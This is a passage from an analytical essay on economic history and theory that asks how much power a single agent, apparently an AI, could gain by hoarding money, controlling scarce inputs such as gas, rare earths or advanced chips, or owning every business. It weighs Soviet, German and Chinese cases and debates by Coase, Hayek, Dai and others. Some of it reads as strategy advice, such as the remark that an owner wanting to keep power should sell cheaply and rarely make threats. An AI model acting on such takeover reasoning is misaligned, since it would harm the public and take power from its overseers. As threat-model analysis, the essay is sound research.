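Some of the 1970 cheques did bounce. During the next strike, in 1976, one publican put up a banner saying he would not cash cheques. If an agent hoarded the money, nobody would know when to expect it back. People would then need promises payable in something else, or a new currency.

### Roubles and empty shops

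The Soviet Union is the usual example of people turning away from an official currency. Soviet households had more money than they could spend, which was the opposite of the islanders' problem.

After a currency reform in 1947, the Soviet government kept prices stable by fixing them, according to *The Role of Inflation in Soviet History* (Efremov, 2012). Wages kept rising. If a shop receives 100 pairs of shoes priced at 60 roubles and 300 people want to buy a pair, 200 of them will go without. In a free market, the shop would raise the price until only 100 people still wanted to buy, and the higher price would give factories a reason to make more shoes. At a fixed price, the shoes go to people who queue earliest or know the manager, and the other 200 go home with their 60 roubles unspent. The factory makes as many shoes as the plan requires, and the planners know little about what people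 want.

Economists call this repressed inflation. In the equation, M rises while P can't move and Y barely responds, so V has to fall, and people keep their roubles for longer. Efremov writes that by 1985 the money supply was many times larger than ordinary trade needed. Millions of households had built up small hoards they never wanted.

People who had money but couldn't find goods looked for other ways to get them. One was blat, the Russian word for getting things through contacts and favours. A butcher might put aside good meat for a doctor and expect to skip the queue at the clinic. People also gave vodka in exchange for small jobs, such as repairing a tap. Vodka worked rather like money because it kept well and a plumber who didn't want to drink it could pass it on to someone who did.

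Even powerful people traded like this. *Shopping in Beriozka* (Ivanova, 2013) describes a Communist Party official responsible for the electronics industry who could take as many television sets from a factory as he liked but could not get a video recorder. He offered a colleague a couple of televisions if she would buy him a recorder in a special shop that didn't accept ordinary roubles.

Such swaps are harder to arrange than purchases. The official had to find someone who could get a video recorder and also wanted televisions, whereas a person with usable money only has to find a seller. Favours are even less convenient, because people can rarely pass them on to a stranger.

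### Checks for foreign currency

The special shop belonged to a network commonly called Beriozka ("little birch tree"). *The Second Currency in the Soviet Union* (Loeber, 1978), written after a sabbatical year in Moscow, was one of the first descriptions of how Soviet citizens paid there. State agencies issued paper vouchers called checks, which had values printed in roubles but were sold only for foreign currency. A Soviet check was a receipt for money the holder had already paid, unlike an Irish cheque, and people could spend it in the special shops much like a banknote.

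Loeber uses a pair of imported women's shoes to show how much more a check was worth than the roubles printed on it. The price was 60 roubles in both special and ordinary shops, but the ordinary shops had none. Someone who had bought checks with dollars at the official exchange rate paid the equivalent of about 13 roubles for the shoes. A buyer without foreign currency would have paid 300 to 480 roubles, because checks cost five to eight times their face value on the black market.

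People paid 300 roubles or more instead of 60 because they couldn't otherwise find the shoes. The gap roughly shows how little roubles were worth to people who wanted imported goods, though it doesn't apply to bread, rent or bus fares, which roubles did buy.

Sailors, diplomats, engineers on foreign projects and writers with foreign publishers could obtain checks legally. Loeber wrote that it was a crime for ordinary citizens to acquire or use them, but that a deal in checks worth up to 25 roubles at the official exchange rate brought only a fine of at most 50 roubles. Drawing on Soviet archives and about thirty interviews with former customers and shop workers, Ivanova found that from 1976 the authorities treated illegal dealing in checks as petty profiteering. Illegal dealing in foreign cash, by contrast, could in theory lead to a death sentence.

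The checks had no names on them, and shop assistants almost never asked customers to prove they had a right to the checks. Some people in Leningrad bought a one-rouble check just to get in and look around. A former employee of the agency that ran the shops believed it had left out the names on purpose, so that senior officials who never travelled abroad could shop there too.

The shops did a lot of business. The Moscow branch sold about 8,000 cars in 1970, while individuals in the whole country bought 123,000 with ordinary roubles. Loeber guessed that all the shops together sold about 50 million roubles' worth of goods a year, but warned that he could be far off. In the archives, Ivanova found a turnover of 257.6 million roubles in 1978 for Moscow alone, which suggests that his guess was far too low.

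### Shortage and the second economy

In most trade outside the plan, people paid in roubles rather than checks or vodka. They sold vegetables from their private plots, goods they had queued for in state shops, and things they had made with materials taken from work. Economists call such trade the second economy or the informal economy. Some of it was legal, including sales at the collective farmers' markets, where sellers set their own prices.

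*Shortages and the Informal Economy in the Soviet Republics* (Kim and Shida, 2014) examines whether this informal trade relieved shortages or made them worse. It covers all 15 Soviet republics from 1965 to 1989, using household budget surveys that had been kept secret in the archives. Kim and Shida measured shortage by dividing households' money income by the value of the goods that state and cooperative shops had in stock. They measured informal trade by dividing household spending on informal markets by each republic's net material product, the Soviet measure of output. This measure excluded food that families grew and ate themselves.

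Informal spending was typically about 15 per cent of output, but ranged from 6 to 33 per cent depending on the republic and the year. It was highest in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Household income was typically about six times the value of the shops' stock.

Kim and Shida found that shortages and informal activity made each other worse. In most of their estimates, when the shortage measure rose by 10 per cent in a republic, the informal share rose by 1 to 2 per cent. When the informal share rose by 10 per cent, the shortage measure rose by 3 to 4 per cent.

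Shortages send people to informal markets, and informal markets can in turn make shortages worse. The second effect is more surprising, because informal producers add to the supply of goods, and some earlier economists thought they stabilised the system. Kim and Shida suggest that informal producers took materials from state factories, that state firms preferred to sell where prices were higher, and that people spent their informal earnings in the official shops. For example, a plumber paid in roubles for a private job had more money to spend when he queued for shoes.

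There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The positive link between shortage and informal trade appears only when we follow each republic over time. If we pool all the republics and years, more shortage goes with less informal trade (correlation −0.55). The shortage measure also counts everything on the shelves, including coats that nobody would wear.

To separate cause from effect, Kim and Shida also had to assume that some conditions directly affected only shortages or only informal trade. They assumed that population density directly affected only shortages, but in several of their own estimates density is also linked to informal trade. I trust the finding that shortages pushed people into informal trade more than the finding that informal trade deepened the shortages.

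### How far the comparison goes

Kim and Shida's data provide little evidence about people leaving a currency, because the trade they measured was in roubles. A Georgian farmer who sold tomatoes for three times the official price was avoiding the state's prices but willingly took its money. The same is true of much of the unmet demand that *Reforming the Soviet Union* (Zhukov and Vorobyov, 1991) describes as spilling over from the shops into the black market.

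The checks aren't an example of people inventing their own money either, because the state printed them to collect foreign currency, decided who could have them, and changed the rules when it liked. Soviet citizens could receive gifts of money from abroad as vouchers for the special shops. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov used vouchers from a magazine fee to buy food for prisoners in the camps. In 1976 the government stopped exchanging private gifts for vouchers. Loeber thought this was aimed at dissidents and people trying to emigrate. When the agency replaced one type of voucher with another in 1977, holders could exchange the old ones only if they showed they had acquired them legally. In January 1988 the government announced it would withdraw the checks and close the shops.

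The biggest difference is that price controls had left people with too many roubles, while a hoarder would leave them with too few. When Russia freed most prices in 1992, prices rose more than tenfold within the year and destroyed savings that families had built up over decades, as Efremov describes. If an agent hoarded money in an economy with free prices, prices would fall and the shops would stay full, so people would have less reason to pay with vodka.

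Russia later in the 1990s is closer to the hoarding case. The government no longer controlled most prices, but many firms were short of cash, so they paid suppliers, workers and even taxes in goods such as coal, tyres or cloth. Economists still disagree about how much of this barter the shortage of money explains. Firms also used barter to hide income from tax collectors, and to avoid admitting that nobody would pay the full price for their products.

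The Soviet experience is better evidence about ownership than about money. The state owned nearly all the factories, land and shops, and could imprison people for unauthorised trade, but citizens still traded among themselves on a scale worth a noticeable part of national output. From 1919 the Bolsheviks even tried to do without money altogether by distributing goods directly, and in 1921 workers received 93 per cent of their wages in kind, according to Loeber. Output collapsed, peasants and sailors rebelled, and the government had to bring back a stable currency and allow some private trade.

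But the second economy existed for decades without removing the government from power, and it didn't serve everyone equally. A translator with a foreign publisher could buy a car without waiting. A woman in Samara told Ivanova that on her salary she couldn't even think about buying checks. Substitutes for the rouble also couldn't create goods that the country didn't make. Zhukov and Vorobyov list sewing machines and automatic washing machines among the products that had a single producer in Russia. A customer with dollars or vodka might get to the front of the queue for one, but someone else would then go without.

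Switching to another money helps even less if the owner of the goods accepts that money too. From 1931 to 1936, a chain of Soviet state shops called Torgsin sold scarce goods for foreign currency, gold and jewellery. During the famine of those years it sold mostly food, and many families depended on it to survive. They could pay with something other than roubles, but the state had the food, so it got their gold and used it to pay for new industry.

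## How much power does control of a scarce good give?

An agent that already controlled the only source of something essential would be in the same position as the Soviet state when it sold food through Torgsin. How much it could demand would depend on how well people could manage without the good and how long they would need to find an alternative.

### One input among many

Economists often study this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, or CES function. Suppose an economy makes its output Y from one scarce input E, such as energy, and from everything else, X, such as labour and machines. If each quantity is a multiple of its starting level, the function is:

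Y = [s × E^r + (1 − s) × X^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here s is the scarce input's initial share of total costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is constant. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes Y = E^s × X^(1−s). When σ is 0, nothing can replace the scarce input, so losing half of it halves output.

If the supply of the input changes, its share of costs becomes:

share = s × E^r / [s × E^r + (1 − s) × X^r]

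The same share in terms of prices is:

share = s × p^(1−σ) / [s × p^(1−σ) + 1 − s]

In this version, p is the price of the scarce input relative to the price of other inputs, and starts at 1. The two formulas agree because users respond to a higher price by using less of the input, so E/X = p^(−σ).

Suppose an input accounts for 5 per cent of costs and its owner withholds 90 per cent of the supply. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and output falls by 31 per cent, to 1/(0.05 × 10 + 0.95) = 0.69 of its original level. The table shows the result for other elasticities and for smaller cuts.

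| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost after a 20% cut | Output lost after a 50% cut | Output lost after a 90% cut | Input's share of costs after a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 31% | 86% | nearly 100% |

Cutting the supply of the scarce good by a fifth does little harm in any row of the table. If the supply is cut by nine tenths, the economy may lose 7 per cent of its output or nearly all of it, depending on the elasticity.

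An owner who only wanted income wouldn't withhold 90 per cent of the input. If σ is 1 or more, withholding reduces the owner's income. If σ is below 1 and the input costs nothing to produce, the owner earns most when the input's share of total costs reaches 1 − σ. With σ at 0.1, the owner would withhold 44 per cent. Output would fall by 22 per cent, and the owner would receive 90 per cent of what was left. Everyone else would receive about 8 per cent of the old output, down from 95 per cent.

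For that to happen, the input's relative price would have to rise about 300-fold. People would try almost any alternative before paying that much, and governments would probably step in. If users adapted until σ was 0.5, the same 44 per cent cut would reduce the economy's output by only 4 per cent, and the owner's share would be 8.5 per cent. The owner could still do lasting damage if it used its temporarily high income to buy assets that kept their value.

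### Weeks and years

In the first weeks of a shortage, people have to use the machines they already own. A glassmaker needs time to switch a furnace from gas to oil. Households can turn down the heating at once, but replacing a boiler takes longer. New mines and redesigned motors take years. Economists call this tendency to adjust more over time the Le Chatelier principle, after a similar rule in chemistry.

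Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, report a review of past estimates for natural gas, which found that users typically cut their consumption by 1.8 per cent within a year of a 10 per cent price rise, and by 6.8 per cent in the longer run. These figures imply demand elasticities of 0.18 and 0.68. In the CES function, the elasticity of demand for the scarce input equals σ if the price and quantity of other inputs stay the same, so these elasticities can stand in for σ in the example of the 5 per cent input. A 90 per cent cut in that input would then reduce output by 81 per cent with the short-run elasticity and by 18 per cent with the long-run one. This is only a rough illustration, because the estimates come from ordinary price changes, not from cuts anywhere near 90 per cent.

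A whole economy can usually adapt faster than a single factory. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, explain that even if managers are right that their own plant can't run without gas, they may be wrong to conclude the same about the economy. If one plant stops making fertiliser, farmers can buy it from a country where gas is still cheap.

### Germany without Russian gas

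Russia gave economists an unusually clear test of this in 2022. Germany had been getting about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia, mostly through pipelines, and had no terminal of its own for shipped liquefied gas. On 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann and colleagues forecast that German GDP would fall by between 0.5 and 3 per cent in the short run if Russian energy imports stopped. In one of their harsher scenarios, where industry and households lost 30 per cent of their gas and σ was only 0.1, GDP fell by 2.2 per cent.

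Many people in business and politics thought this was far too optimistic. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent. The head of the chemicals company BASF asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work.

Germany kept buying, but Russia cut the flow through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it completely at the end of August. According to Moll and colleagues, between July 2022 and March 2023 Germany lost gas equal to 41 per cent of its earlier consumption. Extra imports from other countries, including Norway and the United States, were equal to 33 per cent of that consumption. Germans also used 20 per cent less gas than before, and some of the extra supply went into storage. Mild weather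 explained less than 13 per cent of the savings in 2022.

Industry cut its gas use by 26 per cent. Production fell by almost 20 per cent in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, but only slightly in other industries. Without substitution, industrial production would have fallen by about as much as gas use. BASF, for example, made less ammonia in Germany and more at its plants abroad. The government gave households money based on their past gas use, so those that used less still saved the full market price of the gas they didn't use.

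German GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022. It shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Gas went from about 1 per cent of national spending to about 4 per cent, which gives another way to estimate the damage:

loss of output ≈ average of the old and new cost shares × fall in supply (in logarithms)

Before the cut-off, Bachmann and colleagues worked through a case in which gas imports fell by 30 per cent and their share of spending rose from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent. Multiplying the average share, 3 per cent, by the logarithm of 0.7, about −0.36, gives a loss of about 1 per cent.

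Moll and Schularick were assessing a forecast they had helped to write, and growth figures can't show how Germany would have done with Russian gas. They admit the original model left out one important effect. When energy bills rise, people spend less on other things, and the businesses that sell those things lay off workers. In a published comment on their paper, the economist James Hamilton objected that the simple calculation rules out a recession from the start, because it assumes workers and machines stay fully employed. But he agreed that this effect was limited in Germany in 2022. Estimates of the damage from the whole energy crisis, which included much more than the loss of Russian gas, run to about 4 per cent of a year's GDP, still far below the worst predictions.

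The German case is less reassuring if one agent controls most of the world's gas. Germany lost one supplier and could outbid other countries for gas from the rest, so its total consumption fell by only a fifth. Moll and colleagues calculate that a cut of a fifth reduces output by 2.7 per cent if gas accounts for 1 per cent of costs and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.05. With the same cost share and elasticity, a cut of nine tenths would reduce output by 87 per cent.

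Russia probably got more from the threat than from the cut-off. Moll and colleagues write that fear of catastrophe persuaded the German government not to ban Russian gas, and that many people thought fear of retaliation made the government more cautious about helping Ukraine. Once the gas stopped, Russia had much less to threaten Germany with. The owner of a scarce good can therefore have a lot of influence if people overestimate how much they need the good.

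### Rare earths

China's restrictions on rare earths lasted longer and won more concessions. Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, lamps and catalysts. Chinese mines produce most of the world's rare earths, and Chinese refineries process over 90 per cent of the total, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

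In September 2010, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim. Japanese companies then reported that rare earths had stopped arriving from China, and the disruption lasted about two months. China denied imposing an embargo, and it is still unclear how much it withheld. China had also cut its export quota for that year by about 40 per cent. Japan released the captain before the end of September, but China was also putting pressure on Japan in other ways.

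By the middle of 2011, several rare earths cost at least ten times as much outside China as they had in early 2010. Oil refiners changed their catalysts to use less lanthanum, and magnet makers found ways to use less dysprosium. Mining companies opened or reopened mines in Australia and California. By 2013 most of the price increase had disappeared. After the World Trade Organization ruled against China's export limits in 2014, China dropped them.

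Substitution was only a partial success, because the low prices that followed ruined some of the new producers. The company that had reopened the Californian mine went bankrupt in 2015. The Australian company Lynas survived with help from Japanese lenders. Users had little reason to pay extra for metal from a safer source while Chinese metal was cheap, so China still did most of the refining when the next dispute began.

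In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. They included dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep working at high temperatures. Within weeks, the price of dysprosium in Europe had roughly tripled, and Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets. In October, China added five more rare earths to the list, along with some processing equipment. It also claimed the right to control products made in other countries with Chinese rare earths.

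Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea at the end of that month, and China suspended the October rules for a year. In return, the United States halved a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods that it had justified by the fentanyl trade. It also suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China had won real concessions in about seven months, but most American restrictions on advanced chips remained.

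The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that on 9 November 2026, China extended the suspension only until 10 January 2027. The licensing rules from April 2025 are still in force. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has also suspended its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. That suspension lasts until 27 January, but exporters still need licences and can't supply the American military. China's position hasn't protected it from new demands either. In late November, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

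Chinese officials can use licences to decide which foreign companies receive these metals. Deciding who receives a good is part of controlling an economy, but the licences cover only a few materials. They also don't let officials tell Ford what to build, even though officials can stop a car plant by withholding magnets.

Rare earths also show why a cheap input can matter. Suppose an input accounts for one ten-thousandth of an economy's costs and loses 90 per cent of its supply. Output falls by 0.1 per cent if σ is 0.5, but by 72 per cent if σ is 0.1. Nothing close to a 72 per cent fall happened in 2025, because companies had stocks, China continued to grant some licences, and most of the economy could carry on without new magnets.

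Users could stop depending on Chinese suppliers if they were willing to pay for alternatives even when Chinese metal was cheap. In July 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the Californian mine's current owner, MP Materials, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The deal includes a large new magnet factory, which isn't due to open until 2028. An owner of a scarce good that wanted to keep its power would sell cheaply for as long as possible and rarely make threats, to avoid giving people a reason to make such deals.

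### Land, energy and chips

Land is the hardest of these to replace, because nobody can make much more of it. Users can respond by building taller houses or growing more on each field, but this can take decades. If land accounted for 5 per cent of costs and σ was 0.5, an agent that withheld half of all land would reduce output by about 5 per cent. But land has hundreds of millions of owners, and an agent would need a very long time to buy half of it. The agent could more easily take control of one port or the land around one city, and people who depended on that place would have to negotiate or move.

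Energy is easier to replace, although a shortage can do more damage at first. Moll and colleagues report that spending on oil rose from about 1.5 per cent of world GDP to 7 per cent during the oil shocks of the 1970s. Spending on gas rose from about 1 per cent to 3.5 per cent in the recent crisis. American GDP fell by 2.5 per cent after the first oil shock. Drivers had little choice but to pay for petrol, so they spent less on other things, especially new cars. Higher energy and land prices also reduce what people can buy with their wages.

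No single agent is likely to control most of the world's energy, because many governments own oil and gas fields and people can generate solar power almost anywhere. But an agent could control one region's gas pipeline or electricity grid. Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December 2022, less than ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. It got through that winter mostly by using less gas, buying more from Norway, and importing liquefied gas through its neighbours' terminals. A region without such neighbours might need several years to build a replacement. If the agent cut off a region's electricity, hospitals and water pumps would run short of backup power within hours or days.

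Advanced chips are the most plausible of these for one agent to control. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. An agent that controlled either company could decide who got the chips that the largest AI systems need, including whether its competitors got them. But it would need the consent of governments, which already restrict what both companies can sell to China.

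Users would need years to build their own supply of chips. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips and could buy ASML's machines. ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to turn the newest kind of machine into a commercial product, so a competitor starting from nothing might need more than ten years. In the meantime, users could keep using the chips they already had, make do with older designs, and write more efficient software. A halt in chip sales would therefore mostly prevent them from expanding, whereas a gas cut-off can stop a factory within days.

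The owner of the chip plants would also depend on other suppliers for minerals, electricity, chemicals and spare parts. If it refused to sell chips, the companies and governments that supply these things could refuse to sell to it. VOA reports that many people saw China's mineral restrictions of December 2024 as retaliation for American limits on chip technology.

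## Could one owner run everything it owned?

An agent that owned the chip plants could try to stop depending on its suppliers by buying them, and then buying their suppliers. Even if it overcame the rising prices and the owners who held out, and bought every business in the economy, it would still have to decide what each one should make and who should receive it.

Economists have argued since 1920 about whether one central authority could plan a whole economy, and since the 1930s about why firms stop growing long before they are as large as an economy. AI has renewed interest in both questions.

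### Why there isn't one big firm

Lenin had said that Russia would run its economy as one big factory, and many Western economists thought this was impossible. Yet the West already had some very large factories, in which managers rather than prices determined who did what. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, the British economist Ronald Coase (1991) recalled wondering as a student how these factories could exist if the economists were right.

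*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist because using a market has costs, which economists now call transaction costs. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate, and write a contract for each exchange. A bakery could hire someone new for each batch of bread, but it is cheaper to employ a baker who agrees, within limits, to do what the manager asks.

*The Nature of the Firm* goes on to ask why, if firms save on these costs, one big firm doesn't carry on all production. The American economist Frank Knight, whom Coase quotes, had pointed out that the hope of monopoly profit gives a firm a reason to expand without limit, so competition can survive only if something makes firms less efficient as they grow.

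Coase thought that organising work inside a firm has costs too, and that these rise as the firm grows. Managers with more to oversee make more mistakes about where to put people and materials. A firm therefore stops growing when organising one more task in-house would cost as much as buying it from someone else.

Suppose the first task costs a firm 1 cent to organise, the second 2 cents, and so on, while buying any task on the market costs $5 in searching and bargaining. The firm will organise 500 tasks and buy the rest. If AI cuts the cost of organising work inside the firm by 80 per cent, the firm grows to 2,500 tasks. If AI cuts the cost of using the market by 80 per cent instead, the firm shrinks to 100. If both costs fall by 80 per cent, it stays at 500. One firm would run everything only if the next task always cost less to organise than to buy.

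### Prices as a source of knowledge

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state couldn't use its resources sensibly. He thought machines and materials could have no real prices unless private owners bought and sold them, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025).

Suppose the islanders can build a fishing boat with 60 planks and 10 days of work, or with 40 planks and 20 days. If a plank costs 1 note and a day's work costs 3, the first method is cheaper, at 90 notes against 100. If planks rise to 4 notes, the second is cheaper, at 220 against 270. The boatbuilder can choose by price alone, whether planks rose because a storm flattened the forest or because the neighbours are all building barns. Without prices, he can't tell which method wastes more.

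The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* quotes his later claim that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that nobody has the numbers to put into the equations. A haulier knows that a lorry will come back half empty on Thursday, and a shopkeeper knows which customer always wants peppermint ice cream. Such knowledge is scattered among millions of people, many of whom couldn't put it into words, and it soon goes out of date. Their buying and selling affects prices, so others can respond to this knowledge without having it themselves.

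In the 1960s the American economist Murray Rothbard applied Mises's argument to private firms. A boatyard that owns a sawmill can charge itself the price other people pay for planks. But if it bought every forest, sawmill and boatyard, nobody else would trade planks, and its accountants would have to make up a price. Each market it absorbed would add another part of the business where it couldn't tell profit from loss. A single owner of everything would have the same problem as a socialist state.

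Rothbard's limit matters most near the end of a takeover. A firm with 90 per cent of the sawmills can still see what the other 10 per cent charge, though its own size may have distorted that price. It can also look at prices abroad, as the Soviet bloc did when it used world market prices to guide trade among its members. Even a sole owner would have to pay wages and sell to consumers, so it would have some real prices. It would lose the prices of everything between labour and consumer goods, such as planks, steel and machine tools.

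### Doing the sums

A planner who knew every stock and every way of using it could calculate substitutes for the missing prices, called shadow prices. The shadow price of a plank is the value of the extra output that one more plank would make possible. The calculation is difficult because of its size. With one well-known family of methods, the worst-case work can grow with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of goods, so doubling the number of goods multiplies the work by about eleven.

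In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs write that allocating scarce resources among people with different wants would remain a hard problem even for very advanced systems, though they allow that someone may find an efficient way to do it. An owner could also manage with rough calculations, seeing what ran short and trying again, as large companies already do with their inventory. Better computers weaken this limit on central control more directly than any other.

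### Getting knowledge out of people's heads

Firms were moving local knowledge to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart linked its shops to its Arkansas headquarters by satellite, and managers there came to decide which items each shop stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to let firms move far more of this knowledge, because it can learn from recordings of skilled people at work even when those people can't explain what they do.

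AI may also make some knowledge easier to copy without anyone putting it into words. A master baker needs months to train an apprentice. Chatterji and colleagues point out that a machine's skills are stored in its model weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so another machine can have the same skills as soon as someone copies the weights.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a formal model to work out when one headquarters should own everything. In their example, two people manage cafés for a franchise. Each decides how much effort to put into learning what her neighbourhood likes, and then bargains with headquarters over the proceeds. Nobody can write this effort into a contract, so each manager works harder if she has more to gain in the bargaining.

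Let v be the value that a little more effort by a manager adds when headquarters works with her and her café alone. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies v by λ. If the manager owns her café, she could instead walk away and still produce a fraction α of v by herself. The model's bargaining rule gives a weight of 1/6 to what she and headquarters could do together and 1/2 to what she could do alone. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if:

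λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

If she could produce half the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better overall whenever this condition holds, and may be better even when it doesn't.

The result reverses if managers can't pass on what they know. Owning one café then doesn't help headquarters bargain with the other café's manager, because the first café is useless without its own manager. Managers should then own their cafés, as Hayek concluded. Once AI can record what they know and pass it on, headquarters should own the cafés again.

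Headquarters also needs enough capacity to use the information. If it can handle only K out of N cafés, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, coordination must multiply the value of effort by about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, 2.4 if it can handle fifty and 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that AI able to do all the thinking people do would lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

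Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some exceptions to central control by AI. AI may do badly in rare situations that leave little data to learn from, and a distant controller may react too slowly when milliseconds matter. Laws could require a human to make some decisions, and people may prefer a human judge or pilot. They think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy.

Their model answers Hayek's point about scattered knowledge well, but it doesn't address Rothbard's. The café chain sells coffee to the public and can buy flour at a market price, so everyone knows what its output is worth. The model doesn't cover an owner that also has the flour mills, the farms and the oven factory.

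### Managers who want different things from the owner

Large firms also waste effort because the people in them have different goals. A department head asks for a bigger budget than she needs, a salesman promises what the factory can't deliver, and the owner pays auditors to catch them both. Economists call the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest the principal-agent problem.

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that this is the main reason companies stop growing. Dai also argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work that people can do, could remove it. If all the workers in a company were copies of one system that wanted whatever the chief executive wanted, they could ask each other for information and believe the answers. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run everything.

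He also pointed to a gain from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose one firm owns the island's only mill and another owns its only bakery. Milling and baking cost nothing, and bread sells at a price of 1 − Q, as the spring water did. The miller earns most by charging 1/2 for flour. The baker then sells 1/4 of a unit of bread at 3/4, so the miller earns 1/8 and the baker 1/16. A single owner of both would supply the bakery with free flour and sell 1/2 a unit of bread at 1/2, earning 1/4. Customers get twice as much bread at two thirds of the price, and the owner earns a third more than the two firms combined. Competition among millers and among bakers would be better still for customers, but a merger of this kind can make a very large owner more efficient as well as more powerful.

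Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found much of this compelling but had several reservations. Copies with the same goals still have different information, and keeping them all informed takes time and computing power. In Shah's own experience of large companies, his difficulty was more that the plan was too large and complicated to understand than that he disagreed with it. The argument also applies less well to a collection of specialised AI services, which might conflict with each other much as human departments do. Because competition law already limits companies, he was more worried about a government putting its economy under one system.

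Dai answered that a company whose staff all shared its goals could let each division run like a separate business, and step in only where coordination was worth the effort. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest probably hurt firms more than the other difficulties did. Dai stayed somewhat unsure, partly because the economist Robin Hanson had said that even people with identical goals can coordinate badly.

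Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines what this would mean for Google. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to its software and share what they learned with a central system. Patel gives this picture a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right. He also expects the conflict between shareholders and those who run the company to get worse, because the AI in charge would know everything about the company while shareholders would know as little as they do now.

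An AI system that owned the company itself wouldn't have this problem with shareholders. It would still have to keep its copies' goals the same through years of different work, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible on that scale. If it succeeded, it would remove one of the main reasons human firms stay small.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Some commercial knowledge doesn't exist until someone takes a risk. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita went ahead anyway, and people discovered that they liked listening to music while walking. No amount of data on what they already wanted would have shown this.

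The Walkman is strong evidence against planning from surveys but weaker evidence against a single owner. Morita was a boss who overruled his staff, and one owner of everything could take the same risk. It would find out whether it was right as long as customers were free not to buy the product.

The owner would have more trouble with goods that only firms buy. If ten firms can use a new alloy, each must decide how much of its own money to bid, knowing that it will lose money if it bids too much and lose the alloy to a rival if it bids too little. A sole owner could set up ten divisions and let them bid against each other, but it would still decide how much each could spend and which were allowed to fail. If copies of one system ran all ten, they might well make the same mistake, and there would be no outsider to profit from noticing it.

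Patel gives a similar reason for doubting that one firm would absorb the whole economy. Planning inside a firm may be faster than market competition, but it needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market economy. A firm that grows too large may keep getting better at meeting targets that no longer have much to do with what people want.

A more intelligent owner could make better guesses about prices, but those guesses still wouldn't be bids from other people. AI weakens this limit less than any of the others. It's hard to say how much damage the lack of outside bids would do, because no firm has ever been large enough to test it, and the socialist states that faced it had many other problems.

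Martinelli makes the stronger claim that no AI could ever replace the market, because planning removes entrepreneurs. In his view, entrepreneurs set themselves new goals, whereas AI systems only find ways to reach goals that others give them. This argument would not apply to an AI system that chose new goals, as an agent trying to take over an economy might.

In Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018), the economist Alex Tabarrok granted that computers of the day might be able to run a small economy from 1800. He argued that they could never perfectly organise a modern one, because firms and individuals would be using AI to make their own decisions. The planner would have to predict systems about as capable as itself, so more computing power would also make the economy harder to plan.

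Several readers of Marginal Revolution objected that a planner doesn't need to predict every detail, just as you can guess what a friend would like for lunch without being as clever as she is. Another reader explained how rough guesses can go wrong. Suppose the planner believes workshops don't care whether they get copper or silver, but in fact copper leaves them with a little useful scrap. They all ask for copper, and when the planner rations it, they all ask for silver.

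Tabarrok's argument is strongest when many people own capable AI and no system is far ahead of the others. If one agent owned every business, their AI systems would follow its orders, and it would have to outguess only the systems that worked for customers and employees.

### Will AI make firms larger or smaller?

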